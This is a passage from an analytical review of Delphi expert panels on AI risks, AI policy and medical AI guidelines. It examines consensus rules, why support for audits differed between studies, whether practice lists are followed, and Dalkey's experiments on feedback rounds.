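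| Consensus | Share on two neighbouring points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 80% | 84% thought that resources for enforcing the EU's AI Act were important for keeping it up to date |
| Medium | Above 70% | 78% said the same about updating the Act through secondary legislation |
| Low | Above 60% | 68% agreed or were neutral that the EU should focus on adapting existing laws to AI before adding new ones |
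| None | 60% or less | 58% agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI |

These bands are a poor guide to support, because neutral answers can count towards consensus. On whether EU regulation would drive innovation away, 46 per cent considered it unlikely or very unlikely, 36 per cent were neutral and 19 per cent considered it likely or very likely. That counts as low consensus, because "unlikely" and "neutral" together made up 68 per cent of the answers. On regulating chips, more people were on one side, at 58 per cent, but that counts as no consensus.

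The experts were divided on some AI safety questions. Forty-eight per cent rated severe restrictions on larger and more capable models as desirable or very desirable, 24 per cent rated them as undesirable, and the rest were neutral. One respondent considered concentration of power the major risk and wanted policies on open AI development to address it. An expert with that view may see restrictions on open models as protecting the largest companies, while another may see them as protecting against misuse. More evidence about how dangerous the models are would not settle that disagreement.

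Respondents also leaned against making frontier AI safety the main focus of international cooperation, with a median of 2 out of 5, though answers varied widely. One called the safety debate partly reductive but thought it could still help countries work together. Opinions varied even more on whether to create a new scientific body for AI governance, similar to the physics laboratory CERN or the UN's climate panel. The median was 4, with an interquartile range of 3 on the five-point scale.

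Eighty per cent of respondents disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One respondent cited the UK, where developers promised early access to their models for testing but did not provide it. By contrast, RAND's experts rated voluntary standards as one of the two most promising options.

The contrast is partly due to who answered. Only one person from industry took part in the second European round, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. The experts also faced different choices. The EU had just passed the AI Act, so Europeans could ask for stronger enforcement of it. Americans who expected no comprehensive federal law could prefer voluntary standards as the best option available, even if they would have liked stricter rules. The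 European emphasis on enforcement also matters for how organisers word items. An item saying that regulators should require audits is incomplete unless it specifies who will check the audits and what happens to a developer that fails one.

### The 272-expert panel on AI risks

The panel led from MIT and Queensland was much larger, with 272 participants. They needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example, at an AI laboratory, think tank or government agency) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues emailed experts from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and opened a public form for self-nomination. They invited 826 people from the database and participants' nominations, and 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey, which suggests that about 109 of the 272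 came through the networks or the public form.

The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Universities employed 102 of them, governments 12 and frontier AI companies only nine. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Panellists also rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them. The number qualified to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems.

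The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the ratings, the comments and a summary of them. All three rounds were completed by 214 people (79 per cent), a good result for a long questionnaire. The paper lists 188 authors, many of them panellists. If the researchers offered authorship in advance, the offer may have encouraged people to finish. The published data should allow others to check whether the 58 who left had different views from those who stayed.

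#### An inconsistent consensus rule

Saeri and colleagues applied their strict consensus rule to the ratings of vulnerability (who would suffer from a risk) and responsibility (who should address it). The rule required at least 90 per cent of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. However, their supplement gives the 60 per cent threshold as 50 per cent, and their chart captions mention only the 90 per cent test.

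The difference can change whether an item passes. Suppose 100 experts rate a developer's responsibility, and 20 give a 5, 55 give a 4, 18 give a 3 and 7 give a lower rating. The median is 4 and 93 ratings are within one point of it, so the item passes the supplement's version of the rule. It fails the main text's version because only 55 ratings equal the median.

Consensus was most common at the ends of the scale. When the experts gave a group a median vulnerability of 5, they reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent when the median was 3. The researchers take this to mean that experts agree about the clearest cases, but the consensus rule probably explains part of the pattern. If the median is 5, more than half of the ratings must be 5, because the scale has no higher rating, so the item automatically passes the 50 per cent test. An item with a median of 3 can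 fail it, for example if 40 per cent of experts give a 1 or 2, 20 per cent a 3 and 40 per cent a 4 or 5. The 90 per cent test, however, is harder to pass at the ends of the scale, because "within one point" covers only two ratings there and three in the middle.

#### The effect of "pragmatic mitigations"

Each panellist rated severity over the five years to 2030 by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

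The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The table shows four of the most severe risks, with the relative fall calculated as

relative fall = (business as usual − pragmatic mitigations) ÷ business as usual

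| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | About 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

Saeri and colleagues note that a high probability has more room to fall, so a large drop in percentage points does not prove that a risk is easy to reduce. Using the relative fall partly corrects for this. By that measure, competition stands out from the other three, which is surprising because the researchers consider it a major reason why developers neglect safety. The scenario may explain this result, because panellists had to assume that organisations and governments were making an effort, so they did not have to consider whether a developer would risk falling behind by making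 the effort alone.

The fall in the estimates cannot be credited to any particular practice, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist might have pictured strict protection of model weights and outside audits, and another a few new guidelines. The fall is also unsurprising, since hardly anyone would expect sensible precautions to make a catastrophe more likely. The size of the remaining risk is more informative, and the experts considered it substantial even after reasonable efforts.

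An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it involved more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy, privacy or other values, so 21.5 per cent is not the probability that AI will kill a million people. The published figures are means, which a few very high estimates can raise. If nine panellists say 2 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the mean is 10.8 per cent. Saeri and colleagues present the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated forecasts. They consider them broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten.

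All the panellists could also choose their top three concerns from the full list of risks, which produced a different order. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, included by 26.8 per cent. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but 20th for severity among specialists in that risk. Organisers of a panel on safety practices could likewise ask specialists about the details and everyone about the priorities, then publish both results.

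#### Who should act

The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. Members of the public, whom the experts considered among the most vulnerable, received 2 or 3 for responsibility. Many panellists reasoned that developers' design choices affect everyone further down the chain. One dissenter compared AI to a knife and argued that making manufacturers responsible for knife crime would eventually lead them to make only blunt knives.

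Each responsibility rating combined whether an actor should lead, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. These do not always go together. A cloud company, for example, may be able to cut off a dangerous customer without having caused the danger or having a duty to look for it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the three. They also note that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data will not necessarily resolve them.

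A high rating for developers does not show what developers should do, because the panel did not compare audits with capability tests, incident reporting or better security. Saeri and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. They did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones anyone should adopt or how much they would cost. They suggest a Delphi study to rate mitigations on effectiveness and tractability, citing the 2023 survey. Such a study would be the natural next step for the 50 practices in that survey and the 50 suggestions that nobody rated.

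The researchers' policy conclusions go beyond the ratings. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, presents the need for rules and enforcement as an implication of the study. The argument is that voluntary action will fall short because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers, Peter Slattery, as saying that laws, treaties and "other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary". This economic argument is reasonable, and some panellists made similar points in their comments. But rating both developers and governments as highly responsible is compatible with voluntary standards, compulsory audits or lawsuits after harm occurs. RAND's panel did compare such policies, and saw more promise in the voluntary ones.

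### Why audits did well in 2023 and badly at RAND

At least five differences between the studies could explain why audits had 98 per cent support in 2023 but ranked so low at RAND.

| Difference | 2023 survey | RAND panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Labs commission the audits | Government requires the audits |
| Criterion | Whether labs should do it | How promising it is, including desirability and feasibility |
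| Date | April and May 2023 | January and February 2025 |
| Panel | 51 experts, about half of them from labs | 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy |
| Rounds | One | Three |

The two results also use different measures, a share of respondents and a position on a list, so a policy could in principle win 90 per cent support and still come last among 11 popular options. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because audits also ranked near the top in 2023, with one of the five highest means among 50 practices. Another difference is that the 2023 respondents judged audits alongside other things labs could do, while the RAND participants judged them alongside other government policies.

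#### Who must act

An expert can want every developer to commission an audit and still oppose a law requiring it. The law would have to define an audit, specify who is qualified to carry one out, and set penalties. It might require tests that soon become outdated, or encourage developers to hire the most lenient auditor.

RAND's results are the best evidence that compulsion matters. Its experts put voluntary safety standards among the most promising categories and mandatory safety standards among the least promising. The same panel judged both in the same months, on the same criteria and over the same number of rounds, so none of those factors can explain the gap. The experts must have objected to the compulsion itself or to something that comes with it, such as the need for Congress to act. These results concern standards, but many of the same objections would apply to audits.

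Experts might object to compulsory audits because compulsion makes audits less useful or because it makes them harder to introduce. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, respondents rated audits among the best measures while assuming that the law required them, so they evidently did not think that compulsion made audits useless. But they also assumed good implementation and a competent regulator, which removed many of the practical problems that a sceptic would raise. This suggests that the doubts at RAND were mainly about passing such a law and making it work, not about whether good audits find problems.

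#### The criterion

In the European study, the share of respondents who considered robust global governance desirable was 58 percentage points higher than the share who considered it likely. The panel, date and statement were the same, so the change of criterion alone produced the gap. A similar gap between "labs should do this" and "this is politically feasible" would be enough to move audits from one end of a list to the other.

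It is unclear whether experts in the RAND study doubted only the feasibility of mandatory audits or also their desirability, because the available accounts differ. ThinkTankWeekly reports that the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable but doubted their feasibility, which would make feasibility the main problem for mandatory audits. RAND's summary describes most categories as uncertain on both counts. RAND's description of its own study deserves more weight, so some of the experts may also have disliked mandatory audits. Separate ratings of desirability and feasibility for this category would answer the question.

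#### The date

Opinions could have changed in the 20 months between the studies. Experts had more time to see how audits worked in practice, and some may have lost confidence in them. The high effectiveness ratings in the 2024 survey are evidence against a general loss of confidence, although different people answered that survey.

The date probably affected feasibility more. The chance of a federal law depends on who is president and can change quickly, while an audit's ability to find a dangerous capability does not depend on the president. According to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits by October 2026. RAND's experts might rate feasibility differently now, especially for laws outside Washington. Their low rating is therefore evidence about US politics in early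 2025, and regulators in other countries should not treat it as a lasting judgment on audits.

#### The panel

RAND's experts in technology and policy may have thought more than the 2023 respondents, many of whom worked at labs, about what Congress would pass and what a regulator could enforce. Such differences could easily affect a rating.

Other panels show that the result does not simply depend on whether the experts are American or European. The Europeans in the 2024 policy Delphi rejected self-regulation, but Ojanen and colleagues also cite an earlier Delphi on AI ethics, by Stahl and colleagues (2023), in which formal regulation was among the least supported measures. Those studies also asked different questions, so they cannot show how RAND's experts would have answered the 2023 survey. Nobody can measure how much of the gap comes from the choice of experts without people who answered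 both sets of questions, or two panels that answered the same question.

#### The rounds

Respondents to the 2023 survey never read an objection to audits from another expert. RAND's panellists had three rounds to consider the problems, and they became more doubtful that most categories were feasible. This fits the idea that discussion exposes difficulties people overlook when they first see an attractive proposal.

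But the fall is weak evidence for that idea, given the possible departures and the change of president. Ratings fell in most categories, so their order may not have changed, and mandatory audits could have been near the bottom from the start. The first-round ratings would show whether they were, and would also be fairer to compare with the single-round survey. If audits started high and fell, something between the rounds mattered; otherwise, the explanation must lie in the question, the date or the panel.

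#### What the data can separate

The evidence can isolate two of the five causes of the gap on audits, though only in related cases. RAND's ratings of standards show the effect of compulsion with the panel, date, criteria and rounds held constant. The European ratings of global governance show the effect of the criterion with everything else held constant. Both effects are in the same direction as the gap on audits, and together they are probably the main reason for it. The effects of the date, the panel and the rounds can't be separated, because all three changed together between 2023 and 2025.

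Both results can therefore be right. A developer deciding whether to hire an outside auditor does not need Congress to act, so it can learn more from the 2023 and 2024 surveys, while a campaigner deciding whether to spend the next year on a federal audit law can learn more from RAND. ThinkTankWeekly also describes voluntary standards as possible "scaffolding for future mandatory requirements", so some people who preferred voluntary standards may have seen them as a first step.

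A new panel could separate the causes with little extra work. The organisers would randomly give half the panellists an item saying that developers should commission an audit before releasing a frontier model, and the other half an item saying that the law should require one. Everyone would rate their item for effectiveness, desirability and feasibility. The invented figures below show the share of each group of 40 that gave a rating of 4 or 5.

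| Criterion | Developers commission an audit | The law requires an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 70% | 75% |
| Desirability | 90% | 65% |
| Feasibility within two years | 80% | 20% |

In this example, the legal requirement slightly raises the effectiveness rating, perhaps because a developer could not skip an inconvenient audit. It lowers desirability by 25 percentage points and feasibility by 60. The separate ratings show that compulsory audits did badly mainly because of political obstacles, which a single score for "promise" would not reveal.

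The organisers could then show the group's ratings and reasons to a random half of each group before everyone rated the item again. News would affect both halves, so any difference in how far their ratings moved would be due to the feedback, apart from chance and uneven dropout. With groups of 20, this part of the test could detect only a large effect, so it would need a panel closer in size to the one with 272 experts.

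## Panels that produced practice lists for medical AI

Panels in medicine have agreed on lists of practices for the people who build and test AI, whereas RAND's panel rated policies and the MIT-led panel rated risks. The medical panels' papers document how some items changed during the process, and later studies of published research give some idea of whether people follow such lists.

### FUTURE-AI

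*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 30 practices for developing and using trustworthy AI tools in healthcare. Its 117 experts, from 50 countries, spent two years on what they call a modified Delphi. They count eight rounds, including drafting the paper, a set of online meetings and a final vote. An earlier version of *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same work as seven rounds followed by a vote.

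The organisers began with six principles drawn from the literature: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. For each principle, a working group of three people reviewed the research and proposed six to ten practices. Some practices overlapped. For example, reporting any bias appeared under both fairness and traceability. Removing the duplicates left 55 practices.

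In round 2, the group grew to 72 people, who rated the importance of each recommendation on a five-point scale, commented on its wording and suggested mergers or additions. If a recommendation had more than 90 per cent agreement, the organisers took it forward for discussion, and they merged some of these. They dropped recommendations that drew heavy criticism, mainly ones that prescribed a specific method. This produced 22 recommendations and 16 points of contention.

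The list grew again in round 3, when the organisers widened its scope from medical imaging to healthcare in general. They report a new total of 30 recommendations, including six new ones in a "general" category for matters such as privacy and regulation. But adding six to the previous 22 gives only 28, and the final list has seven recommendations in that category. An item-by-item record of changes, as recommended in the ACCORD checklist, would show where the other recommendations came from.

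In round 6, the organisers asked 44 newcomers, including patient advocates and regulatory experts, to vote on each recommendation, with "did not understand" as one of the options. Where the newcomers did not clearly agree, the main cause was unclear wording or misinterpretation. An AI safety panel could copy this test with little effort. It would be useful because people who have spent months discussing an item may no longer notice that it is ambiguous.

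All 30 recommendations passed the final vote with less than 5 per cent disagreement. The voters were the original 72 experts, some of the 44 newcomers and several later recruits. Most of them had helped to shape the list, and people who disliked the project had little reason to join, so the vote is better evidence of agreement within the group than among everyone who works on medical AI. Unlike in a standard Delphi panel, the experts settled the hardest disagreements in meetings and the questions changed from round to round, so the results cannot show how stable anyone's ratings were.

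#### Four recommendations and their fate

Lekadir and colleagues describe several disputes in enough detail to follow a recommendation from proposal to outcome.

| Original proposal | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Train models on "diverse, heterogeneous data" | Many experts found "heterogeneous" ambiguous | The final version asks for "representative" data |
| Evaluate tools at several hospitals | Some experts put more weight on evaluation at the hospital that will use the tool | The final list includes both |
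| Systematically test tools against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) | Many experts considered this a cybersecurity matter | The guideline mentions such attacks as examples under broader practices |
| Have third parties conduct clinical evaluations | The experts considered this impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited | The final list leaves it out |

The item on adversarial attacks took the longest to settle. It was among the contentious points that the organisers sent back to the panel in round 3, and it remained unresolved until the online meetings in June 2023. Under the published guideline, developers should consider such attacks when managing risks and when listing how input data might vary, which is a much weaker demand than systematic testing.

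Dropping specific methods made the list shorter and easier to accept, but some of the remaining practices are very broad. One of the 30 is to "implement measures to address identified AI risks", although the guideline's explanations give more detail.

The experts also rated each practice as "recommended" or "highly recommended", once for research prototypes and once for clinical tools. They highly recommended 13 of the 30 practices for prototypes and 26 for clinical tools. The ratings help a research team decide what to do first, but they barely help a company with a finished product, because almost every practice has the higher rating at that stage. Separate ratings by stage would still suit frontier AI, where a practice might matter more before a public release than during an early experiment.

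### Surgical AI

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, studied how researchers mislead themselves when they test software that analyses videos of operations, for example to recognise instruments or the stage of the procedure. They started with these mistakes and worked towards practices.

The project began in March 2023 with a survey about the worst problems in testing surgical AI, followed by a workshop. The core team then searched the literature and compiled a first catalogue of pitfalls. They also used AI research tools to look for pitfalls they had missed, and the experts checked the suggestions. The panel started with 60 people and grew to 92, of whom 12 per cent worked in industry.

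Six Delphi rounds followed:

| Round | Task | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the scope | 64% |
| 2 | Revise the list of pitfalls and add missing ones | 70% |
| 3 | Link pitfalls to their consequences and collect first ideas for best practices | 48% |
| 4 | Agree on the catalogue of pitfalls | 53% |
| 5 and 6 | Settle the best practices | 46% and 60% |

The panel approved the catalogue of 18 pitfalls with 98 per cent agreement. The organisers kept only best practices with more than 80 per cent agreement, which left 124, or about seven per pitfall. They do not report how many candidates they started with, so readers cannot tell how selective the panel was.

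Low participation makes the threshold less demanding than it sounds. With 46 per cent of the panel voting, a practice could reach 80 per cent agreement with the support of only

0.80 × 0.46 = 0.37

or 37 per cent of the whole panel. The people who did not vote may have agreed too, but they may also have skipped the round because they had lost interest in the project. Reinke and colleagues acknowledge that uneven participation could have biased the selection.

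One pitfall that shows the value of starting with mistakes is treating every frame of a surgical video as an independent test. A video of a single operation contains thousands of frames, many of them nearly identical, so researchers who do this will think they have far more evidence than they do. The panel recommends reporting uncertainty only at the level where cases are independent, such as the patient or the operation.

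Reinke and colleagues then measured how much this mistake matters. They tested programs that pick out surgical instruments on 2,231 frames from ten operations. When they accounted for which frames came from the same video, the typical confidence interval (the range of plausible values for a program's score) became more than twice as wide. For a program that recognises surgical actions, the intervals became 7 to 13 times as wide. Experiments as well as the panel's votes therefore support this practice, though the researchers tested only some of the pitfalls this way.

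They also checked how common the mistakes were. Of 46 relevant papers from a leading conference in 2023, only one reported confidence intervals. A simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found no general improvement, and the share of papers that didn't make clear whether the researchers had kept an untouched test set rose from 37 to 74 per cent. Only one person screened the later papers, so small differences between the years mean little. These figures predate the list, so a later check could use them as a baseline.

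A list of 124 practices is too long for most teams to adopt in full. Reinke and colleagues want researchers to choose the ones that fit their project, and do not present the list as a compliance checklist. This is sensible for research, but a developer who wants to avoid an expensive practice could decide that it doesn't fit.

### Digital mental health tools

Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024) ran a more conventional Delphi in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*. It covered apps, computer programs and virtual reality for treating mental health conditions, whether or not they use AI. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) assesses the safety of many of these tools with procedures originally designed for drugs, and the researchers asked how to adapt those procedures.

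Twenty experts answered 11 open questions in round 1. Two researchers separately turned the answers into items, compared their versions and agreed on 64. All 20 experts rated the items in round 2. In round 3, the experts could change their ratings after seeing them beside the group's, and 18 completed the round. Forty-one items met the consensus rule, which was fixed in advance and required 80 per cent agreement.

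With 18 people on the panel, an item needed 15 votes to pass, so 14 (78 per cent) were not enough. The panel included no patients or carers, and 65 per cent of the experts worked in higher education, gaps that more rounds could not fix. Of the 16 people who were invited but did not take part, nine came from outside academia.

In round 1 of the study, an expert wrote that the definition of a "serious adverse event" was not fit for purpose in mental health. The definition came from drug trials and covered harms such as death, hospitalisation and birth defects. In round 3, 94 per cent of the panel agreed with the expert, and 83 per cent agreed that a birth defect was not a plausible result of using a digital mental health tool.

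The panel then had to decide what should count instead. Everyone agreed that an increase in intentional self-harm should count, even if it did not lead to hospitalisation. Some experts had also suggested trauma-related flashbacks, but 61 per cent of the panel disagreed. The researchers' final recommendation was further consultation on how to broaden the definition.

The MHRA had already received a similar request in a 2021 consultation with 891 respondents. The government replied that it did not yet have suitable mechanisms for regulating these effects. The Delphi could not assess this obstacle because panellists rated only their agreement with each item, not its feasibility.

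The figure of 41 also overstates the number of practices. One item was "I was not aware that the Yellow Card Scheme is used" for digital mental health tools, which describes the panellists' own knowledge rather than a practice. (The scheme lets patients and health workers report side effects to the MHRA.) The result shows that the MHRA has a publicity problem. Taher and colleagues condensed the 41 items into ten recommendations, but the panel did not vote on those ten in any of the three rounds.

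### Rules fixed in advance

*Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models* (Cacciamani, Eppler and colleagues, 2023) set out the rules for a panel before it started. The project, CANGARU, aimed to produce guidelines for academics who use generative AI in their research and writing. Candidate items would come from a literature review, existing rules at leading journals and publishers, and suggestions from the core team. At least 200 people would rate the items over up to three rounds. Items with at least 80 per cent agreement would go to a meeting for a final decision.

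Under the plan, the core team would still decide what to do with "borderline" items, a term the protocol does not define. Panelists would not rate items again if they had passed in round 1.

Cacciamani and colleagues also wanted to prevent a "Babel Tower Effect", in which many groups write conflicting rules. In March 2023, they listed CANGARU in the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development*, a public register for health research. CANGARU was still in development when another team published GAMER, a guideline on a similar subject. According to *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* (2025), GAMER involved 51 experts from 26 countries and two Delphi rounds. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Kocak (2026) have since added REFINE, a Delphi-based standard for reporting medical research on foundation models and large language models. Even a panel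 with a good protocol may take so long that other groups publish similar guidelines first.

| Study | Source of items | Rounds | Rule | Number in | Number out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE-AI | Literature reviews by six working groups | 8 | Over 90% agreement in round 2, then discussion and a final vote | 55 | 30 |
| Surgical AI | Surveys, a workshop, literature and the panel's suggestions | 6 | Over 80% agreement | Not reported | 124 |
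| Digital mental health | The panel's answers to open questions | 3 | At least 80% agreement | 64 | 41 |
| CANGARU (plan) | Literature, journal rules and the core team | Up to 3 | At least 80% agreement, then a meeting | Not fixed | Not fixed |

The length of a final list depends on what the organisers count as one item, so a shorter list does not mean a stricter panel. FUTURE-AI has a single practice for evaluating tools on outside data, while the surgical panel divided the testing of one type of software into 124 practices.

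### Whether people follow the lists

Most of the evidence on adherence concerns reporting checklists, which tell researchers what to disclose in a paper. Organisers often use Delphi surveys to develop these checklists. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, one of the main checklists, for clinical trials of AI.

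*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) compared published trials with 14 CONSORT-AI items. Almost all the reports (98.6 per cent) stated the AI's intended use in the title or abstract. Only 36.5 per cent fully reported an analysis of the AI's errors, and 33.8 per cent fully described how people interacted with it. None of the relevant reports explained how the researchers handled poor-quality input data.

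Reviews of other medical AI research have found similar gaps. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) found that 34 imaging studies met an average of 71 per cent of CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. The studies did well on basics such as study aims and data sources, but only 21 per cent reported how they handled missing data and 32 per cent tested their model on outside data. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) examined 91 studies. All followed major parts of CLAIM or a similar checklist, TRIPOD-AI, but none followed either in full.

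High adherence does not prove that a checklist changed anything, because authors might have reported the same information without it. To address this problem, *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (2025) compared abstracts on AI in orthopaedic surgery from before (214) and after (308) the publication of TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for prediction models.

| Item in the abstract | Before | After | *p*-value |
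|---|---|---|---|
| Names the performance measures | 96.7% | 98.4% | 0.35 |
| Reports the numbers of participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% | 0.11 |
| All four items studied | 0% | 0% | – |

Nearly everyone was already naming their performance measures, so the 98.4 per cent figure reveals almost nothing about the checklist's influence. The increase in the second row could be due to chance. But eighteen months is a short time, and researchers had probably planned some of the later studies before the checklist came out. The study also covered only abstracts in one field. It is fair to conclude that publishing a checklist did not quickly transform reporting in that field, but not that checklists never work.

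These results also don't show what would happen if journals rejected papers that ignored a checklist. Taher and colleagues' panel unanimously agreed that guidelines "required by journals" could make reporting of adverse events more consistent. That may be right, since authors have more reason to follow a requirement than a recommendation.

Reporting is also only a rough guide to what developers do. A team may analyse its model's errors and leave the analysis out of the paper, or describe a poor analysis in full. FUTURE-AI, which covers development and use as well as reporting, has influenced other guidance. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European imaging society, suggests using it to assess the value of radiology AI, although it counts 28 principles instead of 30. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) adapts several of its practices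 into duties for sonographers, such as checking the AI's outputs and logging its predictions. This suggests that other guideline writers find FUTURE-AI useful, but it isn't evidence that companies build their tools differently because of it or that patients are safer.

### What carries over to frontier AI developers

A medical AI tool usually has a defined purpose, such as finding polyps during a colonoscopy, so developers can test it on relevant patients and researchers can run a trial to see whether it helps. Reinke and colleagues cite a trial in which polyp-detection software did not improve the detection of adenomas, the polyps that matter clinically, although earlier tests had shown better detection. Results like this give a panel solid evidence about which tests are misleading.

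Frontier models have thousands of uses, and many of the harms that worry safety researchers have never occurred. FUTURE-AI's first universality practice, in which developers define the clinical settings for their tool, has no simple equivalent for a general-purpose model. A panel could make the task more manageable by taking one risk at a time, for instance by asking how to test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

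The surgical panel's approach would probably work well for that kind of question. Panellists could first agree on ways capability tests go wrong, such as giving up after the model's first refusal or using test questions that were in the model's training data. They could then match practices to each mistake, and researchers could measure how much the mistake changes a model's score. This would give at least some of the practices better support than expert opinion alone. The approach would not work for practices such as whistleblower protection, whose effects are much harder to measure in an experiment.

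The medical panel's objection to third-party evaluation is weaker for frontier AI. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices since 2017, according to Reinke and colleagues, and outside evaluation of every one would require many evaluators. Frontier AI has so few developers that it would need few audits, even if each were far more difficult.

Medicine's clearest advantage over frontier AI is enforcement. Researchers need journals to publish their work, and companies need regulators' permission to sell medical devices. The EQUATOR Network also lets guideline writers see what others are preparing, and advises them to seek permission before extending an existing guideline. Frontier AI has no equally established place for expert lists, and developers can publish safety reports on their own websites without an editor's approval. Even with medicine's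 stronger enforcement, researchers often leave out the harder items. Organisers of a panel on frontier AI should therefore ask, for every practice, what evidence would show that a developer had followed it and who would check. Before publishing the list, they should also record how many developers already follow each practice, so that a later study can test whether the list made a difference.

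## Experiments on whether the rounds improve judgement

Nobody can check whether RAND's panellists were right to become more doubtful about AI policies, because their questions had no known answers. Researchers have mostly tested whether rounds improve judgement by asking questions with known answers. They usually find a small improvement, although many participants were students answering trivia.

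### Dalkey's almanac questions

In 1968, Dalkey and his RAND colleagues paid students, mostly from UCLA, to estimate almanac facts, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make a reasonable guess. A group typically answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its answers, and then answered again. In all, 14 groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers.

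Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured errors as ratios:

error = |ln(*M* ÷ *T*)|

*M* is the group's median and *T* is the true answer. The error is 0.69 whether the median is twice the true answer or half of it.

Dalkey compared the first two rounds on 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89 of them, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. It improved in 64 per cent of the cases where it changed, which is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the 11 groups in this comparison got worse more often than it got better. But the errors shrank only slightly, partly because many of the first medians were already close to the truth.

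People might also improve simply by thinking again. To check this, Dalkey asked two groups to answer a second time without any feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour.

| Change from round 1 to round 2 | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day later, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| A day later, with feedback (control group) | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Half an hour later, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

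Neither group improved without feedback. Dalkey wrote that both groups showed definite improvement once they received it in a third round, but his figures support this only for the half-hour group, which improved on nine questions and got worse on five. The other group improved on six and got worse on six. Rowe and Wright later cited two studies in which people who answered repeatedly without feedback did at least as well as those who received it.

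### Agreement before and after feedback

Dalkey's students tended to be more accurate when they agreed with each other. On the questions they felt most confident about, the median answer was typically off by a factor of about 1.15 when their first answers were closest together, and by a factor of nearly five when they were furthest apart.

After feedback, however, the same amount of agreement was a weaker sign of accuracy. The answers moved much closer to each other than to the truth, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. Students whose first answers were far from the median changed them the most. Being far from the true answer also led students to change their answers, but this effect was much weaker.

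If every panellist moved to the median, the panel would agree perfectly, but the median would be no more accurate than before. A panel on safety practices should therefore publish its first-round spread beside the final one. Close agreement in the first round is better evidence of accuracy than agreement in the final round, at least for factual questions, because the panellists reached it without seeing each other's answers.

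### Questionnaires and face-to-face discussion

In his first comparison of Delphi with face-to-face discussion, Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five. Each group discussed ten questions in person and answered another ten by questionnaire over four rounds. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion group's answer was closer on seven. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time.

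In the second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's results and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before giving a third answer.

| Stage | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After written feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Discussion changed more of the medians than written feedback did, but it made almost as many worse as better. Because discussion always came after the written feedback, panellists may already have made some of the easiest corrections.

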